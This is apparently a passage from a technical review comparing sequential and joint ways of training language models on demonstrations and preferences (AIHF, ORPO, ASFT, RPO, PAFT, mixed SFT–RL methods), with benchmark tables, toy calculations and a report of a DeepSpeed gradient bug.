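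The better target depends on what the model is for, but a developer who wants the sharper policy can also get it from the joint approach by fitting the reward first and then halving β.

This suggests a fairer comparison. Double the joint log-odds, so that both policies have the same target, and then compare their variances. If both sources reflect the same probability, the sequential variance is larger by a factor of

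$$\frac{(m+n)^2}{4mn}.$$

The factor is 1.2 for 100 demonstrations and 40 comparisons, and 3 for 100 and 10. When the two datasets are the same size, it is exactly 1, and pooling does not improve precision. Much of the difference between 0.923 and 0.786 is therefore a difference in sharpness. The joint fit has a statistical advantage only when the datasets differ in size, which is also when Li and colleagues expect it to matter most.

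Another of their examples concerns coverage. Fifty responses have nearly equal rewards, and the 2,000 demonstrations happen to include none of the last five. SFT gives those five a probability of zero, and because the sequential policy multiplies the SFT probabilities, no number of comparisons can raise them above zero. The joint policy recovers the five responses from the comparisons. The example favors joint fitting, because it has 200 comparisons of every pair, and the total of 245,000 easily outweighs the demonstrations. A neural network would never assign a probability of exactly zero, but it can come close enough to cause the same problem.

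The average also depends on starting from a uniform policy, but in practice π₀ is usually an SFT model. If π₀ already favours A by 4 to 1, the demonstrations count twice, in π₀ and in the reward. With β = 1 and the Bradley-Terry term that the algorithm uses, the A and B data then give odds of about 6.1 to 1, or a probability of 0.86, roughly halfway between the joint and sequential answers.

### Do demonstrators and judges follow the same reward?

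There is evidence that the same person's demonstrations and preferences can differ. Bıyık and colleagues cite a study in which people preferred an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they drove themselves. In another study they cite, people consistently took too much or too little risk in their demonstrations, depending on what they stood to gain or lose.

If the experts and the judges want different things, the joint policy is a compromise that depends on how much data each group supplies. In the A and B example, suppose the developer collects 4,000 comparisons instead of 40 and A still wins three quarters of them. The joint policy's probability of choosing A drops from 0.786 to 0.751, although neither group's preferences have changed. The sequential policy's probability stays at 0.923. Setting λ by hand removes the dependence on sample size, but the developer then has to decide how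 far to trust each source. As with any pooled estimate, a difference between the sources does more damage as the data grow.

A weaker assumption is that the groups share a reward but differ in how consistently they follow it. The coefficient κ in the robotics work allows for this difference. With only two possible responses, no amount of data could distinguish an inconsistent expert from a small difference in reward between the responses. Across many prompts, a developer could estimate one common coefficient, but the AIHF objective has no such parameter, only a weight λ that changes how much the demonstrations count. The coefficient κ would instead change what the demonstrations imply about the reward.

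The sequential pipeline can also be interpreted without this assumption. Demonstrations establish which responses are plausible, and comparisons determine which of those are better. On this reading, multiplying the odds is deliberate, and there is no single quantity that both datasets estimate.

### Experiments with AIHF

Li and colleagues first tested AIHF on Pythia models and Anthropic's HH dialogues. Their demonstrations were 10,000 winning responses from the preference data, and the remaining pairs were available as comparisons. Both datasets therefore reflected the same judges' preferences, so it was about as safe as it can be to assume a single reward. All the runs started from SFT models.

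The table shows scores for the 1-billion-parameter model, with their spread across runs. The scores come from a separate public reward model. SPIN uses only demonstrations, running DPO with the demonstration as the winner and the model's own response as the loser. "Direct AIHF" minimizes a weighted sum of the SFT and DPO losses.

| Method | 10,000 demonstrations, 5,000 comparisons | 10,000 demonstrations, 10,000 comparisons |
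|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.463 ± 0.093 | 0.474 ± 0.052 |
| SPIN | 0.625 ± 0.048 | 0.625 ± 0.048 |
| SFT, reward model, reinforcement learning | 0.710 ± 0.085 | 0.896 ± 0.095 |
| Direct AIHF | 0.752 ± 0.036 | 0.798 ± 0.026 |
| AIHF | 1.167 ± 0.157 | 1.190 ± 0.069 |

AIHF with 5,000 comparisons did better than the sequential pipeline with 10,000. Its lead shrank from 0.46 to 0.29 when the number of comparisons doubled, as one would expect if the demonstrations were making up for a shortage of comparisons. AIHF also stayed closer to its starting model.

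Pooling the data can't fully explain AIHF's gains, because Direct AIHF uses the same two datasets and gained far less. With 10,000 comparisons, it even did worse than the sequential pipeline. AIHF also keeps updating the reward against the policy's latest responses, while the sequential pipeline optimises against a fixed reward model. The Atari agents exploited frozen reward models, which suggests that this difference could matter a great deal. Li and colleagues don't report a run that updated the reward continually but ignored the demonstrations, or one that used the demonstrations but kept the reward fixed. Either would have separated the two effects.

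The larger experiment used Mistral-7B, with 208,000 UltraChat dialogues as demonstrations and 61,100 comparisons from UltraFeedback. Here the two sources differed, since one OpenAI model wrote the dialogues and another, GPT-4, judged the comparisons. The starting model had already gone through SFT on UltraChat. The hardware couldn't run AIHF with PPO at this size, so Li and colleagues improved the policy with DPO on new responses ranked by the learned reward. The average covers six tests of reasoning, knowledge and truthfulness.

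| Model | Average | TruthfulQA | GSM8K (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT starting model | 59.46 | 42.96 | 39.88 |
| SPIN | 60.35 | 43.66 | 39.50 |
| DPO | 63.19 | 53.17 | 39.20 |
| Direct AIHF | 64.29 | 60.03 | 39.80 |
| AIHF | 64.75 | 58.38 | 40.56 |

AIHF beats DPO by 1.6 points, and more than half of that lead comes from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. The comparison includes no conventional run with a reward model and PPO. Li and colleagues present Zephyr-7B-β, which averaged 61.68, as the reinforcement learning baseline, but its developers trained it with DPO.

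Another result casts doubt on how much the demonstrations contributed to Direct AIHF. Li and colleagues tried three weights on the demonstration loss, with the preference loss fixed at a weight of 1. The average score rose as the demonstration weight fell, from 63.46 at 0.01 to 63.80 at 0.001 and 64.28 at 0.0001. The table shows the version with the lowest weight, whose loss is almost pure DPO. Its 1.1-point lead over the DPO run is therefore probably due to something other than the demonstrations, such as training settings or chance.

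The reward models are a cleaner test of pooling. Li and colleagues scored them on RewardBench, which checks how often a reward model ranks the better of two responses first. A reward model fitted only to the comparisons averaged 71.15%, and one fitted to both datasets averaged 72.63%. The gain came entirely from reasoning, which rose from 69.22% to 76.75%. Accuracy fell by about a point in both chat categories and barely changed on safety. Zeng and colleagues explain that the pooled model in this test learned from demonstrations paired with responses from the starting model, so most of AIHF's continual updating was absent. In that setting, adding more than three demonstrations per comparison brought a modest and uneven benefit.

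The strongest case for replacing the first stage came from simulated robots. Li and colleagues trained controllers for three walking and running tasks with 10,000 demonstration samples and 20,000 preference samples. The demonstrations came from highly skilled agents and the comparisons from weaker ones. In the HalfCheetah task, the demonstrations averaged a true score of 11,635, against 9,434 for the preferred behaviour in the comparisons and 7,226 for the rejected behaviour. A reward model fitted only to the comparisons had no examples of behaviour as good as the demonstrations.

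The sequential runs began from a policy that imitated the demonstrations, and reinforcement learning improved it only slightly. AIHF began from a random policy and still overtook them in all three tasks. This is the only one of these experiments in which joint training had no first stage. The agents used to produce both datasets had trained on the same true reward, so the assumption of one reward held by construction.

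### Learning a reward from demonstrations alone

Some of AIHF's advantage may not require preference comparisons. Zeng and colleagues applied inverse reinforcement learning to the same Mistral SFT model, using only UltraChat, the demonstrations it had already been trained on. On MT-Bench, where a language model grades answers to 80 two-turn questions, the average score rose from 5.37 to 6.33 after one round and 6.60 after two. SPIN reached 6.16 after one round and then fell to 3.29. Ordinary SFT had evidently not extracted everything useful from the demonstrations, so comparing AIHF with a sequential pipeline mixes the gain from using demonstrations better with the gain from combining both kinds of data.

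The practical algorithm uses a different loss from the theory. The theoretical gradient raises the reward of demonstrated responses and lowers the reward of the model's own, but for a fixed policy the corresponding loss has no lower bound. Zeng and colleagues therefore use the Bradley-Terry loss, treating each demonstration as the winner of an artificial comparison with a response from the model. In the A and B example, once the model writes A as often as the experts do, A wins and loses equally many of these comparisons, so the loss pushes the rewards of A and B closer together. With a uniform starting policy and β = 1, demonstrations alone lead to odds of 2 to 1 for A instead of 4 to 1. Adding the 40 human comparisons, with every observation weighted equally, gives A a probability of about 0.69 instead of 0.786.

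Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *InverseRLignment*, identify a different risk. Demonstrations usually come from people or a stronger model, and their wording and format differ from those of the model in training. A reward model trained to distinguish demonstrations from that model's outputs can succeed by recognising the author's style, without learning anything about quality. Reinforcement learning would then reward superficial imitation. The risk grows as the model improves, because differences in quality shrink while those in style remain.

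Their remedy is to leave the demonstrations out of the reward model's training data. They first fine-tune the language model on the demonstrations, then use the fine-tuned model's responses as winners and the original model's as losers. Both models come from the same family, so their responses are harder to tell apart by style. They tested this on HH prompts with demonstrations from GPT-4, using each reward model to pick the best of several responses from the SFT model. GPT-4 also acted as the judge.

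| Reward from demonstrations against | Task | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model without selection | Harmlessness | 67.7% | 14.7% | 17.6% |
| SFT model without selection | Helpfulness | 93.2% | 3.9% | 2.9% |
| Reward from human comparisons | Harmlessness | 42.2% | 35.1% | 22.7% |
| Reward from human comparisons | Helpfulness | 31.8% | 29.8% | 38.3% |

A reward learned without human comparisons did better on harmlessness and slightly worse on helpfulness than one learned from the human votes in the HH dataset. The judge had also written the demonstrations, which may have favored the first reward.

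The warning applies directly to AIHF. Its pooled reward model for Mistral-7B learned from UltraChat demonstrations paired with responses from an SFT model, and Sun and van der Schaar consider this pairing the most open to this kind of error. The UltraFeedback comparisons in the same training set may limit the damage, because GPT-4 judged those responses on criteria such as helpfulness and honesty. But the responses came from a diverse set of models, so the reward model could still use style to predict which one GPT-4 rated higher. Li and colleagues did not measure how much their reward depended on the source of a response.

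## Do single-stage losses beat fine-tuning followed by preference optimisation?

AIHF needs a reward model and keeps updating it during training. A simpler form of joint training combines imitation and preference terms in one loss on the policy and minimises it on a fixed dataset. ORPO and ASFT, two such losses from 2024, were designed to replace the usual two stages. In the most careful comparison so far, both worked better when a separate SFT stage came first and only the preference part of the loss was used afterwards.

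### ORPO

Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) motivated *ORPO* with a weakness of SFT. When they fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter model on only the winning responses in the HH dialogue data, the probability of the losing responses rose too. The SFT loss raises the probability of the demonstrated tokens but penalises no particular alternative, so a model that learns to write dialogue also becomes more likely to write bad dialogue.

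ORPO, short for odds ratio preference optimisation, adds a penalty for the losing response. Let P(y) be the average probability per token of a response, computed as a geometric mean, and let its odds be P/(1 − P). For one comparison the loss is

$$L_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log P(y_w) \;-\; \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\text{odds}(y_w)}{\text{odds}(y_l)}\right).$$

The first term is the SFT loss on the winner, averaged over its tokens. The second falls as the winner's odds rise relative to the loser's. Here λ multiplies only the second term, and the first keeps a weight of 1. The loss doesn't use a reference policy, so a training step needs two forward passes instead of DPO's four.

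If the winner's tokens have an average probability of 0.4 and the loser's 0.3, the odds are 0.67 and 0.43. Their ratio is 1.56, and the preference term is 0.50 before multiplication by λ. P is the average token probability, not the probability of the whole response, so these are not odds in the ordinary sense.

The preference term changes the weights in the direction

$$\frac{1}{1+\text{odds ratio}}\left[\frac{\nabla \log P(y_w)}{1-P(y_w)} - \frac{\nabla \log P(y_l)}{1-P(y_l)}\right].$$

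The factor in front shrinks once the preferred response is clearly ahead, much as in DPO. The denominators amplify the gradient more when a response is likely, multiplying it by 1.1 when P is 0.1 and by 10 when P is 0.9. Hong and colleagues write instead that the amplification occurs when a response is unlikely.

They chose the odds ratio over the plain ratio of probabilities because it reacts more strongly to the same difference (1.56 against 1.33 in the example above), so a smaller gap between the responses is enough to lower the loss. They argue that a plain ratio would suppress the losing response too harshly in a model that hasn't yet adapted to the task.

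In the A and B example, ORPO's preference term has the strange effect of making the policy favour the judges' choice less. With only two responses of one token each, the odds of B are the inverse of the odds of A, so the odds ratio of A to B is the square of the odds of A. If the developer has only the 40 comparisons, imitating the winners gives A odds of 3 to 1, while ORPO gives 2.6 to 1 at λ = 0.1 and 2.0 to 1 at λ = 1. Real responses are not complementary in this way, but the example shows that ORPO has no parameter, like β in DPO, that sets how far a given share of votes should move the policy.

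In the original results, ORPO scored higher on AlpacaEval 2 than SFT followed by DPO. With Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters), ORPO won 6.4% of comparisons, compared with 0.8% for SFT followed by DPO. With Mistral-7B, the best ORPO model won 12.2%, compared with 11.0% for Zephyr-7B-β, which was trained with SFT and then DPO. The two Mistral figures each have a standard error of about one point, so the difference between them could easily be chance.

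The sequential baselines were also weak. For Llama-2-7B, Hong and colleagues could not evaluate the outputs of either SFT alone or SFT followed by DPO. They count this in ORPO's favour, but poor settings are the more likely cause, since Meta had already trained a working chat model from Llama-2-7B in stages.

In a more controlled test with three small OPT models, ORPO's win rate against DPO on HH rose with model size, from 42% at 125 million parameters to 71% at 1.3 billion. On UltraFeedback it rose from 49% to 58%. The win rates were computed using a reward model trained on the same preference data.

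### ASFT

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ASFT*, dropped the comparison between the two responses. Aligned supervised fine-tuning (ASFT) raises the winner's probability and lowers the loser's in separate terms, which simplify to

$$L_{\text{ASFT}} = -\log P(y_w) + \lambda\big[-\log P(y_w) - \log(1-P(y_l))\big].$$

P has to be a per-token average here too. The probability of a whole response of several hundred tokens is practically zero, so log(1 − P) would be too, and the loser would have no effect.

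The argument for ASFT is that it avoids a gradient imbalance found in any loss based on the Bradley-Terry model. In those losses, the derivative with respect to the loser's probability is P(y_w)/P(y_l) times as large as the one with respect to the winner's. If the winner has probability 0.4 and the loser 0.1, it is 4 times as large. Wang and colleagues conclude that such losses push the loser down faster than they raise the winner, and that the outcome depends heavily on the starting model. ASFT's derivatives are instead −1/P(y_w) and 1/(1 − P(y_l)).

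That conclusion depends on the scale of measurement. The derivatives of a Bradley-Terry loss with respect to the winner's and loser's log-probabilities are always equal and opposite. On this scale, ASFT's preference term pushes the winner up with a constant strength of 1 and the loser down with a strength of P(y_l)/(1 − P(y_l)), which is 0.11 when P(y_l) is 0.1. ASFT is therefore mostly imitation once the loser is unlikely. In the A and B example, 1 minus the loser's probability is the winner's probability, so ASFT is entirely imitation and the policy ends at 3 to 1 for any λ.

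DPO often lowers the probability of both the preferred and the rejected response, so the problem Wang and colleagues tried to solve is real, even if their explanation is incomplete.

The ASFT experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained with both SFT and preferences, so they can't show that ASFT makes a first stage unnecessary. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests, ASFT won 32.5% of comparisons, DPO 31.8%, ORPO 28.4% and the starting model 21.9%. ASFT's lead over DPO is well within sampling error. ASFT took 13% less time and used 16.7% less memory than methods with a reference model, but it made more errors in mathematics.

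### DPO with an imitation term

Another option, regularised preference optimisation (RPO), keeps the DPO loss, with its reference policy, and adds an imitation loss on the winning responses. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) derived it in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* to guard against fitted rewards that are much too high for responses unlike those in the data.

Their remedy is to choose the policy that does best under an unfavourable reward. Let y be a response from the policy, y′ a response from a baseline policy, and $L_{\text{BT}}(r)$ the Bradley-Terry loss of a reward r on the comparisons. The problem is

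$$\max_{\pi}\min_{r}\; \eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(y)-r(y')\big] - \eta\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + L_{\text{BT}}(r).$$

Among rewards that fit the votes about equally well, the inner minimum selects one under which the policy scores poorly relative to the baseline, so the policy can't gain from a response whose high reward the data don't support.

This looks hard to compute, but under some conditions on the set of rewards, the maximum and the minimum can change places. The best policy for a fixed r is then the exact solution of the penalised objective. Let Z be the rescaling factor in that solution. What remains is to minimise, over r,

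$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\beta\log Z - r(y')\big] + L_{\text{BT}}(r).$$

The exact solution also gives r(y′) = β log(π(y′)/π_ref(y′)) + β log Z. Substituting this removes Z, and since π_ref is fixed, the loss becomes

$$L_{\text{RPO}}(\theta) = L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) - \eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y')\big].$$

The added term is an SFT loss on the baseline's responses. Liu and colleagues use the winning responses as the baseline because the data cover them by construction.

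In a version of the earlier toy problem with three responses, the DPO loss does not determine the third response's probability. The imitation term puts all the probability on the first response.

They also prove a bound. With J for the average true reward and n for the number of comparisons, the trained policy $\hat\pi$ falls short of any other policy π by at most the order of

$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; \frac{(1+e^R)^2\,(C^2+1)\,\iota + \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

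R is the largest possible reward, ι grows with the complexity of the set of reward models, and C is small if the comparisons cover the responses that π would give, even if they miss others. But the constant is very large, with the first factor already about 22,000 at R = 5. The bound also depends on the reference policy and is weaker for policies far from the SFT model.

Liu and colleagues gave imitation very little weight in their experiments. Apart from a factor of β shared by both parts of the gradient, the imitation term raises the winner's log-probability with strength η, which they set to 0.005. The DPO term starts at 0.5 and falls below 0.005 only when the implied reward difference exceeds 5.3. Imitation is thus a slight correction that persists after the DPO gradient has faded. In the A and B example, with β = 1 and the winners as demonstrations, it changes the final odds from 12:1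 to 11.9:1.

The gains were correspondingly small. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 21.15% with DPO to 23.28% with RPO for a Mistral-7B model, and from 15.36% to 15.51% for Gemma-7B. In direct comparisons on 150 held-out prompts, RPO beat DPO 56% and 54% of the time, with a standard error of about four points. During training, the probability of the winning responses fell much less with RPO than with DPO, as the theory predicts. Every run began from an SFT model, so RPO changes the second stage without replacing the first.

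### Imitation as a repair for DPO

In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta also ran a separate SFT stage first. It then trained Llama 3 with DPO plus an imitation loss on the winning responses, weighted at 0.2, to stabilise training and preserve the format of the answers.

Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) needed the imitation term more urgently in *Marco-o1 v2*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on long worked solutions and then applied DPO. The resulting model often reasoned in circles and never answered. On Blocksworld, a planning test, the share of problems without an answer rose from 1.8% to 93.6%. To fix this, they first chose shorter preferred solutions and used a version of DPO that allows for mislabelled pairs. Then they added an SFT loss with the same weight as the DPO loss. The table shows accuracy, with the share of unanswered problems in brackets.

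| Test | SFT only | Modified DPO | Modified DPO with SFT loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 87.4 (0.2%) | 87.5 (3.7%) | 86.8 (0.4%) |
| MATH | 51.4 (5.4%) | 48.6 (15.0%) | 48.6 (8.6%) |
| AIME | 15.0 (30.0%) | 15.0 (45.0%) | 10.0 (31.7%) |
| Blocksworld | 12.4 (1.8%) | 4.4 (47.4%) | 8.6 (9.0%) |
| Instruction following, English | 76.6 (1.7%) | 66.4 (15.6%) | 78.9 (1.9%) |

Adding the SFT loss to DPO helped a great deal with planning and instruction following, though the AIME score fell by the equivalent of three questions out of 60. Compared with the model before any DPO, the results were mixed. A further fix, which ignores the shared opening of each preference pair, brought most scores back to about the SFT level. The SFT loss repaired damage from DPO, but DPO itself added little. Yin and colleagues attribute the damage to forgetting.

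### Training in parallel and merging the weights

Forgetting can occur only when one training stage follows another. *PAFT* (Pentyala, Wang and colleagues, 2024) removed this sequence by training two copies of the same pretrained model separately, one with SFT and the other with DPO, and then merging the changes. Each copy learned an adapter, a small add-on to the weights, so the merged model is the pretrained model plus some combination of the two adapters.

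Merging fails if large changes that matter for one task overlap with unimportant changes from the other. The DPO adapter was sparse, with most entries close to zero, but the SFT adapter was dense. Pentyala and colleagues therefore added a penalty to the SFT loss proportional to the sum of the absolute changes in the adapter, which pushed more than 90% of its entries close to zero. Of the five merging methods they tried, TIES worked best for Mistral-7B. It keeps only the largest changes, chooses the dominant sign for each weight, and averages the changes that have that sign.

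The scores are averages over six standard tests, mostly multiple-choice questions about knowledge and common sense.

| Training | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT alone | 60.6 | 62.5 |
| SFT, then DPO | 63.5 | 58.8 |
| SFT with sparsity penalty, then DPO | 63.9 | 58.9 |
| Parallel, best merge | 64.7 | 65.8 |
| Parallel with sparsity penalty, best merge | 65.2 | 66.3 |

The large gap for Llama 3 is poor evidence against sequential training. DPO lowered the SFT model's score by almost four points, which suggests the run failed, and the settings came from a recipe for Mistral. The gap for Mistral is 1.4 points, and Pentyala and colleagues chose the best of five merges using the same tests. Mistral trained with DPO alone scored 63.3, so SFT added little to scores on these tests.

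Parallel training doesn't remove first-stage error either. Suppose the pretrained model gives A and B equal probability, and the two adapters' effects on the log-odds add exactly. SFT contributes log 4 and DPO log 3, so adding the adapters gives odds of 12 to 1, as in sequential training, and any error in the SFT estimate carries over in full. Averaging the adapters instead gives about 3.5 to 1 and halves the error in log-odds, but it also halves what the model correctly learned from the demonstrations.

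### A controlled comparison

Most of these studies tuned their new method more carefully than the baseline. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) tuned both in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. They trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B entirely on data from UltraFeedback, using its winning responses as the demonstrations for SFT.

The one-stage runs minimised the full ORPO or ASFT loss, starting from the base model. The two-stage runs had one pass of SFT and then one of preference training. One-stage runs could also take two passes, so the budgets were similar. Gorbatovski and colleagues searched over learning rates for both approaches, and over λ for the one-stage runs. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and ordinary win rates on Arena-Hard.

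| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 6.7 | 3.5 |
| ORPO in one stage | 14.8 | 8.4 |
| ASFT in one stage | 14.5 | 7.5 |
| SFT, then full ORPO loss | 13.4 | 7.7 |
| SFT, then full ASFT loss | 11.4 | 7.5 |
| SFT, then ORPO's preference term | 24.1 | 15.3 |
| SFT, then ASFT's preference term | 16.4 | 10.6 |
| SFT, then DPO | 23.4 | 17.5 |

The AlpacaEval scores have standard errors of 0.4 to 0.9 points. ORPO's gain of 9.3 points from separating the stages is far too large to be due to chance. ASFT's gain of 1.9 points is less certain, but its gain on Arena-Hard is clearer. ORPO's preference term and DPO perform about equally, with each ahead on one test.

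Adding an SFT stage first made both methods worse than single-stage training when the imitation term stayed in the loss afterwards. Yin and colleagues saw the opposite, but their imitation term was restraining a DPO run that had gone badly wrong, whereas here preference training was stable without it.

Gorbatovski and colleagues then added a parameter that ORPO and ASFT lacked, β, which multiplies the log-odds inside the preference term. They used UltraChat for SFT and UltraFeedback for preferences. Tuning β raised ORPO's AlpacaEval 2 score by 3.5 points and ASFT's by 8.3, though an earlier abstract credited the same gains to the SFT stage and β together. In the A and B example, ORPO's preference term alone gives A odds of 1.7 to 1 at β = 1, 3 to 1 at β = 0.5 and 243 to 1 at β = 0.1, so β controls how far the votes move the policy.

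With eight preference losses tuned in this way, the choice between odds and reference ratios made no consistent difference. Results depended more on whether the loss compares the two responses, as DPO and ORPO do, or scores each separately, as ASFT does. On Arena-Hard with Llama 3.1 8B, the four losses that compare responses scored between 19.0 and 21.5, and the four that score them separately got between 13.5 and 17.3. If the type of loss had no effect, the four comparing losses would take the top four places by chance only one time in 70. The difference was small or absent with a 3-billion-parameter model.

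The mathematics results don't depend on a language model as judge. Qwen2.5-14B averaged 24.0% on six tests after SFT alone. Following SFT with either ORPO's preference term or DPO raised the average to 32.8%, while ASFT's term raised it to 30.8%.

### Why separate stages might help

One explanation is that the SFT term is redundant, because ASFT's preference term already contains −log P(y_w). Together, the two terms give imitation a weight of 1 + λ and the penalty on the losing response a weight of λ. The ratio of imitation to penalty is 11 to 1 at λ = 0.1 and 2 to 1 at λ = 1, compared with 1 to 1 without the SFT term. Dropping that term after a first stage lets training concentrate on what the model has not yet learned.

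Gorbatovski and colleagues extend the argument to ORPO, whose loss equals ASFT's plus a term that is never positive:

$$L_{\text{ORPO}} = L_{\text{ASFT}} + \lambda\log\!\big[P(y_w)(1-P(y_l)) + P(y_l)(1-P(y_w))\big].$$

The argument is weaker for ORPO because the extra term can offset the imitation. If the winner's probability per token falls from 0.4 to 0.3 while the loser's falls from 0.3 to 0.15, the odds ratio rises from 1.56 to 2.43, so the preference term improves even though the winner has become less likely. ORPO gained the most from removing its SFT term, so redundancy can't be the whole explanation.

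Learning rates are a more convincing explanation. The best rate for one-stage ORPO was 0.00001, and for its preference term after SFT it was 0.0000005, 20 times lower. For ASFT, the rates differed by a factor of 12. A model needs large steps to get from predicting text to answering questions and small ones to adjust its preference between two plausible answers, so a single peak rate is a compromise. A single-stage run that started with mostly imitation and then lowered both the learning rate and the weight on imitation might capture much of the benefit of two stages, but it would effectively be two-stage training.

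Part of the gap may also come from the limited range of λ values tested. The best λ for the one-stage runs was 1, the largest value that Gorbatovski and colleagues tried, so a larger λ, which gives the preference term more weight, could probably have raised the one-stage scores somewhat.

### How much SFT data does the second stage need?

A separate SFT stage is less of a burden if it can be short. Gorbatovski and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on seven portions of UltraChat, from 1% (2,079 dialogues) to all 207,865, and then ran each preference method with the settings that had worked best on the full data. With 5% to 10% of the dialogues, the methods reached at least 95% of their full-data score on AlpacaEval 2, but they did much worse without SFT.

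In the two-step variance formula, using a tenth of the demonstrations multiplies the first-stage variance by ten. The result suggests that this variance was a small part of the total, at least for what AlpacaEval measures. For DPO, the small β explains why. The best value in this setup was 0.003, at which the reward term in the A and B example adds 366 to the log-odds. With only ten demonstrations, the standard error of the reference log-odds would be about 0.8, which is negligible compared with 366.

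With 1% to 5% of the data, DPO and IPO, which both use a reference policy, did better than most of the other losses. A reference estimated from little data was evidently more useful than no reference. Chat benchmarks may also understate the value of demonstrations, because training on UltraFeedback already produces the style that AlpacaEval's judge prefers. A skill that appears only in the demonstrations could need far more of them.

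### Where the comparison doesn't reach

The experiment comparing one-stage and two-stage training used a single dataset in which every demonstration was also the winner of a preference comparison, so joint training had no second source of information. The experiment therefore tests which optimisation method works better on the same information. It does not test whether a single loss would gain from expert demonstrations that are independent of the comparisons.

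Fernando and colleagues did use two sources, GPT-4's demonstrations and the HH comparisons, and the joint methods clearly beat sequential training. The two results may be compatible. UltraFeedback's winning responses are good answers, so a second stage on them moves the model in the same direction as SFT. The HH responses were much cruder than GPT-4's, so training on them last could undo what SFT had taught. Fernando and colleagues also alternated between losses or mixed them with a DPO term, which the controlled comparison did not include. Nobody has yet tested the same tuned set of methods on both kinds of data.

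Gorbatovski and colleagues used only preference data fixed in advance, and they warn that their findings may not carry over to training that collects new judgements of the model's latest responses. They also measured the quality of the final answers, not how much of its earlier ability the model kept under each method, so a one-stage method that scored lower on AlpacaEval might still cause less forgetting.

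## Does mixing demonstrations into reinforcement learning beat doing them in order?

The single-stage losses above learn from a fixed set of preferences, whereas models for mathematics and programming are usually trained with SFT on worked solutions, followed by reinforcement learning in which a program checks the model's own answers. In 2025, several groups moved the demonstrations into the reinforcement learning stage and reported better results than running the two stages in order. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) traced much of that advantage to software bugs that had weakened the SFT baselines.

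### Problems the model never solves

Most of these methods build on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers, often eight, to one problem. Correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

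If all eight answers in a group are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. This happens in 92% of groups when the model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, warns that a run on problems the model never solves looks the same as one that is slow to start.

Adding a demonstration to a group of failed attempts gives the group one success. With seven wrong attempts and one demonstration, the average reward is 1/8, so the demonstration has an advantage of 7/8 and each wrong attempt has an advantage of −1/8.

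The beginning of a demonstration can also serve as a hint. UFT, a method by Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, shows the model most of a solution at first and less of it as training continues. In theory, this reduces sample complexity, the number of attempts that learning requires. Suppose a solution has ten steps with four options each, and only one option is right at each step. A model that guesses needs about a million attempts on average to find the solution. With a hint that covers the first nine steps, it needs about four attempts to find the last one. Once it has learned that step, the hint can cover eight steps, then seven, for a total of about 40 attempts. Hints therefore make the number of attempts grow linearly with the number of steps in this example, rather than exponentially.

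Real models don't guess at random, and they rarely learn a step from one success. The argument also compares hints with reinforcement learning that has no demonstrations. Running SFT first solves the same search problem. If it raises the chance of a right choice to 90% at every step, the model solves the ten-step problem in 35% of its attempts without a hint. The theory explains why demonstrations help, but it gives no reason to use them during reinforcement learning instead of before it.

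### The main methods of 2025

*Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, separates methods that add whole demonstrations to the model's attempts from methods that use only the beginnings of demonstrations. LUFFY, which adds whole demonstrations, groups one with seven of the model's own attempts at each problem and computes the advantages over all eight.

When another policy wrote an answer, reinforcement learning normally corrects for this by dividing the model's probability for each token by that policy's probability. The expert's probabilities are usually unavailable for demonstrations, so the standard practice is to set them to 1. A token's influence on training is then proportional to the probability π that the model already gives it, so the model learns least from the parts of a demonstration that are most unfamiliar to it. LUFFY counters this by replacing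 π in the training objective with π/(π + λ), for a small constant λ. With λ = 0.1, the influence of a token with a probability of 1% rises from 0.01 to 0.083, and that of a token with a probability of 90% falls from 0.9 to 0.09.

ReLIFT collects problems that the model fails to solve during reinforcement learning and periodically switches to SFT on demonstrations for those problems. For each problem, HPT uses SFT if every attempt fails and GRPO otherwise.

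SRFT applies an SFT loss and a reinforcement learning loss in every batch. It weights the two losses by the model's entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. *SRFT* reported a 9.0% advantage over reinforcement learning without SFT on five mathematics benchmarks, but that baseline is easier to beat than SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

Prefix-RFT gives the model the beginning of an expert's solution, lets it write the rest, and trains on the combined text. It imitates the expert's tokens only where the model is uncertain.

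### Two bugs in the baselines

All five methods used the same training set, about 46,000 mathematics problems with solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The main experiments started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model pretrained on extra mathematics. Limozin and colleagues repeated the SFT baseline with different software and got much higher scores than the published ones.

The more damaging bug was in DeepSpeed, a widely used library for training large models. To save memory, developers often split a batch into micro-batches, add up their gradients and then update the weights once. DeepSpeed can also move the optimiser, which performs this update, to the computer's main processor. From September 2024, when developers used both techniques together, only the first micro-batch's gradient reached the optimiser. With four micro-batches, for instance, three quarters of the data in each batch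 had no effect. The bug affected several popular training programs built on DeepSpeed, including TRL, OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory. DeepSpeed has since adopted a correction from Limozin and colleagues. According to the accompanying note, *Fix zero 1 and 2 CPU-offloaded gradient norm (#7967)*, someone had already pointed out the problem in a comment on the change that caused it.

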